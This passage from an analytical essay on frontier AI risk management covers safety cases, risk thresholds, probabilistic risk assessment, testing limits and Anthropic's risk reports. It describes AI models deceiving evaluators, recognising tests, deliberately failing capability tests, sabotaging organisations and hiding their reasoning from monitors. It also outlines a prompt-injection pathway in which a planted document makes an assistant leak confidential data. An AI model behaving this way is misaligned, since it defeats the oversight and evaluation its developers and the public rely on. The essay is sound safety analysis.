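| Weapons material | Written rules and oversight limit output | More than X hours of attacks before a tester succeeds |
| Weapons material | Identity checks keep malicious users out | Tiered access, with retraining only for identified organisations |
| Weapons material | Monitoring after release detects weapons material | X% control rate |

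Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent in AI to an aircraft engineer's design decision. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen is safer than one that can explain it but usually refuses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, although it works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

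But developers show that filtering worked by testing the finished model, and most of the other evidence in the template also comes from tests. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load a wing will bear from its design, whereas an AI developer that changes its training data has to measure the result. This is most troubling for deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might behave well when it recognises a test. The template is therefore better than a simple list of release tests, but it does not give AI developers the kind of assurance that aircraft engineers have.

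### Where severity and probability enter the diagram

Severity appears only in the note that defines catastrophic impact, and the note does not specify a number of deaths. The definition would cover both an attack that killed thousands of people and the extinction of humanity, and the diagram does not require stronger evidence against extinction than against the attack.

The safety case is less explicit about probability. Read literally, its top goal is a promise that no catastrophe will happen, which no developer could prove. The lower claims are more modest because they use the word "sufficiently", but a reader needs a limit to judge what is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues give no numerical level of acceptable risk. They say that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and suggest that AI could use industry standards similar to safety integrity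 levels. They also point to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but applying it still requires someone to decide how bad extinction would be.

The percentages in the diagram measure how well individual safeguards perform, so they cannot supply the missing probability. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a biological weapon, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, so that one person gets help. If one in 100 people with such help would go on to kill at least 1,000 others, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% a year, which is 100,000 times the limit that Buhl and colleagues used. If only ten people a year ask, and one in 10,000 would succeed with help, the chance with the same safeguards is one in a million a year. The developer can measure the 99.9% in tests, but it has to estimate the other numbers from what it knows about attackers.

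Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could assign a probability to every claim in the diagram and combine them into an overall estimate, though they make this optional. For loss of control, there is no relevant history from which to estimate a probability. Ziosi and colleagues find that guidance on using the results of a risk analysis in a safety case is still underdeveloped, and that developers' policies mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to judge the total. If weapons and deceptive alignment each carried a risk just below the limit, their combined risk could be almost twice the limit.

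### Confidence in the argument

Even when a safety case includes a numerical limit, readers must decide how much to believe it. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied this problem by applying a method called Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found it difficult to express confidence as a number, but trying to do so could improve the safety case.

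Small doubts about individual claims can add up. Suppose the top goal in the York template depended on all nine specific claims, and the developer was 99% sure of each. If the claims were independent, the developer could be only about 91% sure that all nine were true. If a failure of the argument meant a 1% chance of catastrophe, then by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, the 9% doubt would add almost 0.09 percentage points to the risk, nearly all of the 0.1% that Clymer's group used as an example. In practice the safeguards overlap, so one false claim would not necessarily make the argument fail. But one cause, such as a model that hides its reasoning, could make several claims false at once.

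Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates easier to reproduce with a version of the *Delphi method*. Normally, experts give separate estimates, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. Barrett's group used language models for the whole exercise. This may produce consistent numbers, but models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a claim is true.

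They also propose a way to decide which *defeaters* to investigate first. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that the evidence seems to support. In an inability argument, one defeater would be that the model could do the task but deliberately failed the test. Searching for defeaters may be more useful than refining the estimates, because a developer can look for signs of deliberate failure without knowing exactly how likely it is.

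### A record for the risk owner

According to Feakins and colleagues, the argument in a safety case shows people inside the company whether the developer has considered the risks systematically, and it makes the risk owner's choice explicit.

They illustrate this with a model that has learned about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer first uses human feedback to train the model to avoid harmful answers. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The developer records each measure and the risk that remains. Training with human feedback can also teach a model to flatter its users, a side effect that the risk owner may decide to accept.

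This makes the risk owner's job look too easy. Flattery is a minor problem compared with the chance that someone gets help with a weapon despite all the developer's safeguards. A useful record would name the person who accepted that risk, give their estimate of its probability, and list the further safeguards they rejected. If a disaster followed, nobody could claim that the risk had gone unnoticed.

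Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team should write the case and another should review it before senior management decides. An explicit argument also helps after release. If users bypass the identity checks, for example, managers can see which claims depended on those checks and whether the rest of the argument still holds.

### A document that outsiders can attack

A safety case lets critics outside the company challenge a specific claim. Feakins and colleagues, for example, challenge a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The template gives evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but lacks an argument for why that evidence is enough. A critic would struggle to find such a gap in a loose collection of test results.

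Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it harder for the public to check whether a regulator has reviewed them properly. Length is already a problem in older industries. According to Hazards Forum, British offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the AI system were on trial. Ord and colleagues similarly advise that one team of physicists should try to show that a danger is real. The idea of a risk case came from an inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally supposed to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered them and rejected them.

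### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned an independent review from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explained that the aircraft already had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, and another company, QinetiQ, had an independent role.

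According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left many hazards "open" and "unclassified" and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. This gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ a false sense of security. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports consultancy fees of more than £3 million and a widespread assumption, based on years of successful flying, that the aircraft was safe. The safety case therefore became a documentation exercise and missed design flaws that had existed for decades.

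Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised a culture of "paper safety", with long documents in obscure language, little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If its last five models caused no disaster, its staff might start by assuming the sixth is safe and look for evidence to confirm it.

The Nimrod case partly supports Feakins and colleagues, because the aircraft's safety case came long after its design and could not have influenced it. But it also weakens their position, because three experienced organisations working in the engineering tradition they want AI developers to learn from still failed to prevent the accident. Methods from that tradition will not help much if the people using them have already decided that the system is safe.

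Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six principles for improving safety cases: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Haddon-Cave recommended calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to the danger. According to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator formed after his review, the government rejected four of the 84 recommendations, including the new name. That rejection is a poor reason to dismiss the proposal from Clymer's group, which is to add a second document that argues the other side, rather than to rename the existing one.

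### Risk reports instead of safety cases

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Redwood Research, 2025) that developers publish a *risk report*, which collects the evidence for and against catastrophic risk but need not conclude that the model is safe. It would describe dangerous incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and any risks that the evidence is too weak to rule out. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company would comment on the report and on anything the company had removed before publication.

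Greenblatt's main concern is that researchers asked to write a safety case will tend to look for reasons to believe the model is safe. He thinks the pressure to do so is worse because a company that could not make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway. He also expects companies to write cases that do not deal seriously with the risks that worry him most, so readers would learn more from the underlying evidence.

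Greenblatt considers the objection that using risk reports means giving up the developer's burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a developer writing a safety case should conclude that it cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. In a risk report, the same developer might conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action.

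Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because the developer gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They read him as criticising safety cases produced at release, which they also reject. This answers his complaint about evidence but not his complaint about motives, because a team that gathers evidence from the start of design still works for a company that wants to sell the model. Greenblatt admits that a risk report would not remove that pressure either, though the people writing it would at least have a duty to report bad news.

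Ziosi and colleagues raise a doubt about safety cases that applies even when their authors are honest. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and the method becomes less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable failures with severe effects. They report that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to use safety cases for particular risks, but they leave open whether the approach suits frontier AI.

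When the possible harm is as severe as extinction, the strongest reason to keep the safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer might never find clear evidence that its model could end humanity, and if it wrote only a risk report, readers could take that lack of evidence as reassurance. Greenblatt suggests a compromise in which the risk report includes both the developer's safety case and independent reviewers' criticism of it. The developer would still have to argue that the model is safe, but readers would see that argument next to the evidence against it.

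## Attempts to put a number on the risk from an AI model

A safety case needs a limit that defines "safe enough", and readers of a risk report need one before they can act on it. A developer can set this limit on the risk itself or, assuming that less capable models are less dangerous, on the model's capabilities.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of harm of a given severity. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that raised the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by more than one in a million. A *capability threshold* is a model ability, such as giving a novice workable instructions for making a known pathogen, that obliges the developer to add safeguards.

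Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit the harm that people care about. A model's capabilities are only one cause of that harm. If twice as many people wanted to build a biological weapon, the risk from a model that could help them might double, even though the model had not changed. A risk threshold also lets a developer apply one limit to both cyberattacks and weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow very different risks without anybody noticing. A developer that sets its limit before it sees the risk estimate will also find it harder to decide afterwards that an estimate above it is acceptable.

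The risk from an AI model is hard to estimate because there have been too few serious AI accidents to calculate a rate. Developers know what their models can do, but governments hold most of the intelligence about possible attackers. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, which would make it harder for any of them to skew the overall estimate. Capability tests also have flaws, but their results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

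They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a developer accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model helps someone kill at least 1,000 people. The developer estimates that 100 people a year will ask the model for help with such an attack, and that one in 1,000 of those who get useful help will succeed. The risk threshold then allows the model to give useful help in at most one in 100,000 cases, and the developer must add safeguards if tests suggest a higher rate.

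The developer can now decide mainly by testing the model, which is easier than estimating the whole risk again for every release. But the risk is still uncertain. If 1,000 people a year ask the model for help instead of the expected 100, it could pass every test and still carry ten times the intended risk. Koessler and colleagues want developers to treat risk thresholds as one consideration among several until risk estimates improve.

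The risk levels that other industries accept vary too widely to be much help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Buhl's group used one in 10 million, which is within that range. The 0.1% that Clymer's group used is 1,000 times the highest figure in the range, if the deployment window is a year.

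The right number also depends on how many dangers the limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer with one limit for cyberattacks and another for weapons would also have to state the total risk it accepts.

By September 2026, developers had followed only part of this advice. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the thresholds in developers' safety policies still mostly describe capabilities or use words instead of numbers. For instance, a policy may refer to "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon without defining how much uplift is meaningful. Anthropic's risk reports also rate risks in words. Developers rely on capability thresholds, as Koessler and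 colleagues recommended, but rarely publish a risk threshold that would let outsiders check whether the capability thresholds are strict enough.

### A probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the chance of a rare disaster by dividing it into smaller events, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. They call this *probabilistic risk assessment*. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues turned the method into a spreadsheet for AI systems.

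The assessor first identifies hazards by working through four groups of features, rather than starting from the best-known dangers. The groups are the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet), and the parts of society it could harm. The assessor imagines each feature as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stays the same, and looks for new harms this would make possible. The system might cause harm by failing at a task, such as running a power grid, or by succeeding at one, such as breaking into a grid.

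The next step is to trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six parts, which they illustrate with an assistant that answers questions using a store of documents:

1. The assistant has a relevant feature: it can add outside documents to its store.
2. This feature creates a hazard: an attacker can plant a document that contains hidden instructions.
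3. An intermediate step follows: the assistant processes the document and stores it.
4. The problem spreads: the assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question and follows the instructions.
5. A final hazard results: the assistant sends confidential data to an outsider.
6. The harm affects an area of life: people's privacy and security.

The assessor can also work backwards from the harm, which may reveal causes that nobody would find by starting from the system.

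To estimate the probability of a scenario, the assessor multiplies the chances of its steps. The chance of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The final probability refers to a fixed period, such as one year or five. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can help design a pandemic pathogen, a 10% chance that, if it can, someone misuses it this way within a year, and a one-in-1,000 chance that such misuse kills at least 500 million people. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in 20,000.

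Assessors choose a band for severity and another for probability, because Wisakanto and colleagues think that exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. The six severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for financial losses, environmental damage and other harms. Most of the nine probability bands cover a factor of ten. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are most of the entries for the three worst severity bands:

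| Chance during the assessment period | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or higher | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 | 5 | 6 |
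| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The pandemic scenario is at risk level 7. If the developer adds a safeguard that makes misuse ten times less likely, the probability falls to one in 200,000 but the risk level stays at 7, which is an example of the range compression that Cox criticised.

The worst severity band has no upper limit, like the catastrophic column of the military matrix, so extinction falls in the same band as a pandemic that kills 500 million people. If only present lives count, extinction is 16 times as bad, and treating the two alike is a modest error compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities. If future generations count, the error could be a factor of many millions.

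The probability scale also has a gap. The lowest band in the table above ends at one in 100 million, and the only band below it starts at one in a trillion. The extinction limit extended from HSE's figure, about one in 800 billion per year, falls in this gap, so an assessor could not use the scale to record that a model had just met that limit.

The spreadsheet produces a report card with the highest risk level for each group of features and the highest overall. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. Using the highest values prevents averaging from hiding a severe danger, but it does not add risks together. Ten independent scenarios like the pandemic, each with a one-in-20,000 chance, have a combined chance of about one in 2,000. That would be level 8, but the report card would show level 7. A careful reader could notice the problem from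 a second table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and probability.

The most useful output may be the log, where assessors have to record their assumptions for each scenario, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. A critic who disputes the one-in-1,000 step in the pandemic example can then substitute another figure and recalculate.

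### Models that combine test scores with expert estimates

Other researchers try to produce a number with an error range. Jackson and colleagues describe a method published in 2025 by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and others. Murray's group starts with a scenario, such as criminals attacking a company's computers, and breaks its yearly cost into factors such as the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, each step's chance of success, and the damage a successful attack causes. The group takes the values without AI from historical data, and experts then estimate how each would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks.

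The experts' answers give a range of possible values for each part. A computer picks a random value from each range, combines them into a figure for the year's damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. A companion paper on cyberattacks used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack studied, in some scenarios because attackers could work faster and in others because less skilled people could take part.

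The final risk estimate can have a very wide error range even if each expert is fairly confident. For example, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack might each have a range whose top is ten times its bottom. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel out, and the top of the range for total damage is 10^√3, or about 54, times the bottom. If the errors all go in the same direction, the top is 1,000 times the bottom.

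Most current risk models assume that the quantities they combine are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. A modeller could estimate these connections, but ten quantities form 45 pairs, and each estimate adds uncertainty.

Krystal Jackson and others have proposed using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that cause it. The diagram can include defences as well as the links between an attack's steps. However, the standard version cannot contain loops, so it is a poor way to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. It can also become unmanageable, because an event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

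The 2026 paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto helped write it, so much of its criticism comes from people who built these methods. Validation is one of the hardest problems. An insurer can compare its flood model with flood records, but people who model AI risk have no past AI catastrophe to compare their models with. They can check whether small changes in the assumptions alter the result, but a stable result may still be wrong.

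A risk model covers only the scenarios built into it, so many risk estimates are effectively lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a developer choose between safeguards, because two risk models that give different estimates of total damage may both show that the same safeguard would prevent more of it. But a developer needs an upper bound to show that its risk is below a threshold.

Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers use language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising agreement between the simulated and human experts, but warn that the approach is circular because the models providing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. More capable models might also give estimates that systematically understate the danger.

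### How much testing can show

Tests can provide only a weak upper bound on how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A developer that has seen no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The developer in the earlier example, whose model is allowed to give useful help in at most one in 100,000 cases, would need 300,000 such tests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million.

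A developer can feasibly run three million tests if each is a short question that software can ask and mark. If each test takes a model a whole day, the developer would have to run 10,000 copies of the model for 300 days. Experiments that measure whether a model helps human volunteers do laboratory work could never reach that number of tests.

A low failure rate per use may still mean many failures a year. A model that handles a billion requests a year and fails once in a million would fail 1,000 times. Whether this matters depends on the harm from each failure, which tests may not measure.

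The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Experts at the workshop worried about models that can recognise a test, and Wisakanto and colleagues note that red teams struggle when a model can detect a test and adapt to it. If a model recognises 99% of the three million tests and always behaves well in those, only 30,000 tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The bound then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and there is no bound if the model recognises every test.

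### Risk over many releases

Even an accurate estimate of the risk from one release can mislead readers about the risk from a long series. If each of *n* releases carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.25% chance per release, 40 releases have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 9.5%. Five developers that each released four models a year would reach 40 in two years. Keeping the combined chance for 40 releases below one in a million would require a chance below about one in 40 million for each release.

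The releases may not be independent. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, and there is a 0.25% chance that the method has a flaw that makes any resulting model catastrophic. The first release would cause the catastrophe if the flaw exists, and all 40 would be safe if it doesn't, so the combined chance is only 0.25%. The actual combined chance is probably between this figure and the one for independent releases, unless the chance per release rises as models become more capable.

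Forty releases without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as for tests, they would show only that the chance of catastrophe per release is below about 7%. They would be even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

### What experts believe

When nobody can measure a probability, researchers can ask people who study the subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no further safeguards against AI risks. These were four of the highest-rated risks:

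| Risk | Average estimate over five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed practical safeguards, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

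The confidence intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of this kind of expert, so the true chance of catastrophe could lie well outside them. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs, not known frequencies.

The definition of catastrophe is also very broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. At $10 million per life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. One expert might have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack and another of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

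The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be combined. For example, a biological attack planned with a model's help could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If all 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 71%.

Estimates for extinction alone are lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, this is about 0.04% a year, or around 300 million times the limit extended from HSE's figure.

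None of these estimates is for a particular model. Before a risk owner could use them to decide whether to release a model, someone would have to work out how much that release would add to the total risk.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

People who doubt that AI is so dangerous have criticized the debate over *p(doom)*, slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that analysts should examine how a disaster could actually happen, and the assumptions behind any number that looks precise. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers opposing apocalyptic claims about technology and the environment, admit that they have no special expertise in AI.

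They also argue that AI safety researchers pay too much attention to extinction and too little to catastrophes that people might cause with AI. They cite, for example, a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

It is reasonable to ask that pathways be examined, and Wisakanto's and Murray's groups are trying to do this. A p(doom) without a pathway gives a risk owner almost nothing to act on. But a developer that has traced a pathway still has to judge how likely it is before deciding whether to deploy. The two authors make a similar judgement when they write that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The 3/*n* rule applies to that claim too, since a lack of known failures is reassuring only if there have been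 many realistic trials. They are right that non-existential catastrophes also matter, but leaving extinction out of an assessment does not show that its probability is negligible.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers should publish probabilities even if they are guesses. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction from AI, but the essay presents only the authors' own views. (Rogero also worked on the spreadsheet for probabilistic risk assessment.) They reviewed five developers' safety policies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for estimating probabilities.

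Collman and colleagues argue that a developer that guards only against the dangers it has identified is assuming that all others are negligible. Anthropic's March 2025 policy, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. The same policy called for a compelling case that Anthropic was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues respond that poor understanding is no reason to think a risk is small. They would want evidence that the risk was below a stated percentage, and similar estimates of the chances that a developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability or to detect one.

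This is a strong criticism, because a developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. The remedy is harder to carry out, because there is no established way to estimate the chance of a danger nobody has thought of, and a developer could choose whatever number suited it. Collman and colleagues answer that critics could then attack the number, which is largely why they want it published. But they already believe that creating superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster, so a low estimate would be unlikely to satisfy them.

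Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that humanity loses control of a highly advanced AI system. The name is awkward, given the doubts about Compton's own figure. A developer today would have to combine test results with guesses about how future systems will behave, so its Compton constant would largely be another expert estimate. As with the colliders, the chance that the argument contains an error could also be much higher than the calculated risk.

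Even so, a rough number can show a change in estimated risk that a label such as "low" would hide. If a developer used the same method to estimate a 0.1% chance of catastrophe for one model and 1% for the next, outsiders would know that its estimate had risen tenfold, even if they trusted neither figure.

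## Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a series of reports since October 2025 on whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. It assesses the models and their safeguards together and rates each danger. Most ratings were "very low" in February 2026 and had risen to "low" by August. Anthropic has disclosed a good deal of evidence, including its own mistakes, but it has not attached probabilities to the ratings.

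### Five reports in ten months

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run for duties that the company might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk that models in use by summer 2025 would act against the company's wishes in a way that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other employees and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but let METR read them and comment on the cuts (Anthropic, 2025).

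Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. The company had promised such a report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it no longer wanted to rely on "difficult and subjective" judgements about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, was the first to cover the whole company. It deals with four dangers. The first is sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. The second is automated research, in which models speed up science so much that they upset the balance of power or escape human control. The third is known chemical or biological weapons, which a person with few resources might make with a model's help. The fourth is novel chemical or biological weapons, which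 would take a better-equipped group.

Anthropic wrote this report under version 3 of its policy, which took effect the same month. Version 3 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Outsiders therefore depend more on the reasoning in the reports.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company offered only to selected customers. The second company-wide report, 186 pages long, followed in August.

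| Danger | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment | Very low, but not fully negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |
| Automated research | Not rated | Very low | Not rated | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Not rated | Very low but not negligible | Not rated | Low |
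| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not rated | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Not rated | Low |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, reports that the ratings for misalignment and known weapons rose in August, though neither went above "low", and that the rating for novel weapons did not change. It describes automated research as staying at "low", although the February rating was "very low". This confusion is easy to make because Anthropic's wording in February was inconsistent. Anthropic called the risk from automated research "low" when introducing the evidence and "very low" in the assessment that followed, and its summary described all four risks as low.

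The ratings in the first row do not all measure the same thing. In February, Anthropic counted harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. In April, it excluded these and referred to "significantly harmful" outcomes instead of catastrophic ones. The August report also excludes honest mistakes, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Excluding mistakes should lower a rating, while including lesser harms should raise it, so a reader cannot attribute the whole change to the models.

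### What "very low" could mean

Anthropic gives no probabilities for the ratings in its February summary or in the assessments behind them. In the August report, thezvi found no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium" and concluded that the verdict was partly based on impression.

"Very low" could reasonably describe a wide range of probabilities. To show how bad a biological attack could be, Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If "very low" meant a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack on that scale, the expected loss would be $16 billion a year. If it meant one in a million, the expected loss would be $16 million a year. A risk owner would spend very different amounts to remove these two risks.

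Anthropic also gives no period of exposure, which the safety rules at Arnold require for every probability. The natural period might be the three to six months until the next report. But a model that corrupted safety research during those months might cause no visible harm until years later, when a more powerful model relied on the results.

It is also unclear whether the ratings describe probability alone or probability combined with severity. Anthropic writes that the value at stake in automated research could be a multiple of that in the other three dangers. Yet it gave automated research the lowest risk rating of the four, without the phrase "not negligible". If the ratings combine both factors, Anthropic must think a disaster from automated research is much less likely than one from sabotage. If they describe only probability, two dangers with similar ratings could have very different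 expected harms.

### Severity as a ratio

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its ordinary sense and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The threshold is much higher than the thousands of deaths that Clymer's group used. But the definition puts a destabilised world economy in the same class as human extinction, and Anthropic does not ask for stronger evidence against the risk of extinction.

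For sabotage, Anthropic avoids the question of how bad extinction would be by comparing one danger with another. It concentrates on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Let *q* be the probability of that catastrophe without sabotage, and *S* its severity:

Expected harm of the catastrophe = q × S

Expected harm added by sabotage = 0.5 × q × S

The second is half the first for any value of *S*. Anthropic therefore concludes that sabotage matters nearly as much as the catastrophe itself, without having to decide whether future generations count. This is a sensible way to choose which dangers to study first.

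The ratio does not help with the decision to deploy, because half of an unknown quantity is also unknown. It also applies only if the sabotage has happened. To find the expected harm from a model, Anthropic would have to multiply by the probability that the model commits the sabotage. If that probability is one in 1,000 and *q* is 1%, the model adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01, or five in a million, to the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is 40,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Anthropic publishes neither the probability of sabotage nor *q*.

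Anthropic chooses its priorities partly by expected harm, according to an appendix, sometimes estimating it roughly and sometimes judging it informally. It also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or limited in the past, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. This rule suits familiar crimes better than extinction, which has no precedent.

### The case against sabotage

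Anthropic bases its case about Opus 4.6 on four claims. First, the company's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Second, the company found no evidence of such goals when it tested the model. Third, the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests. Fourth, the model is not good enough at reasoning secretly or planning long-term to take ambitious harmful actions while software and employees monitor it.

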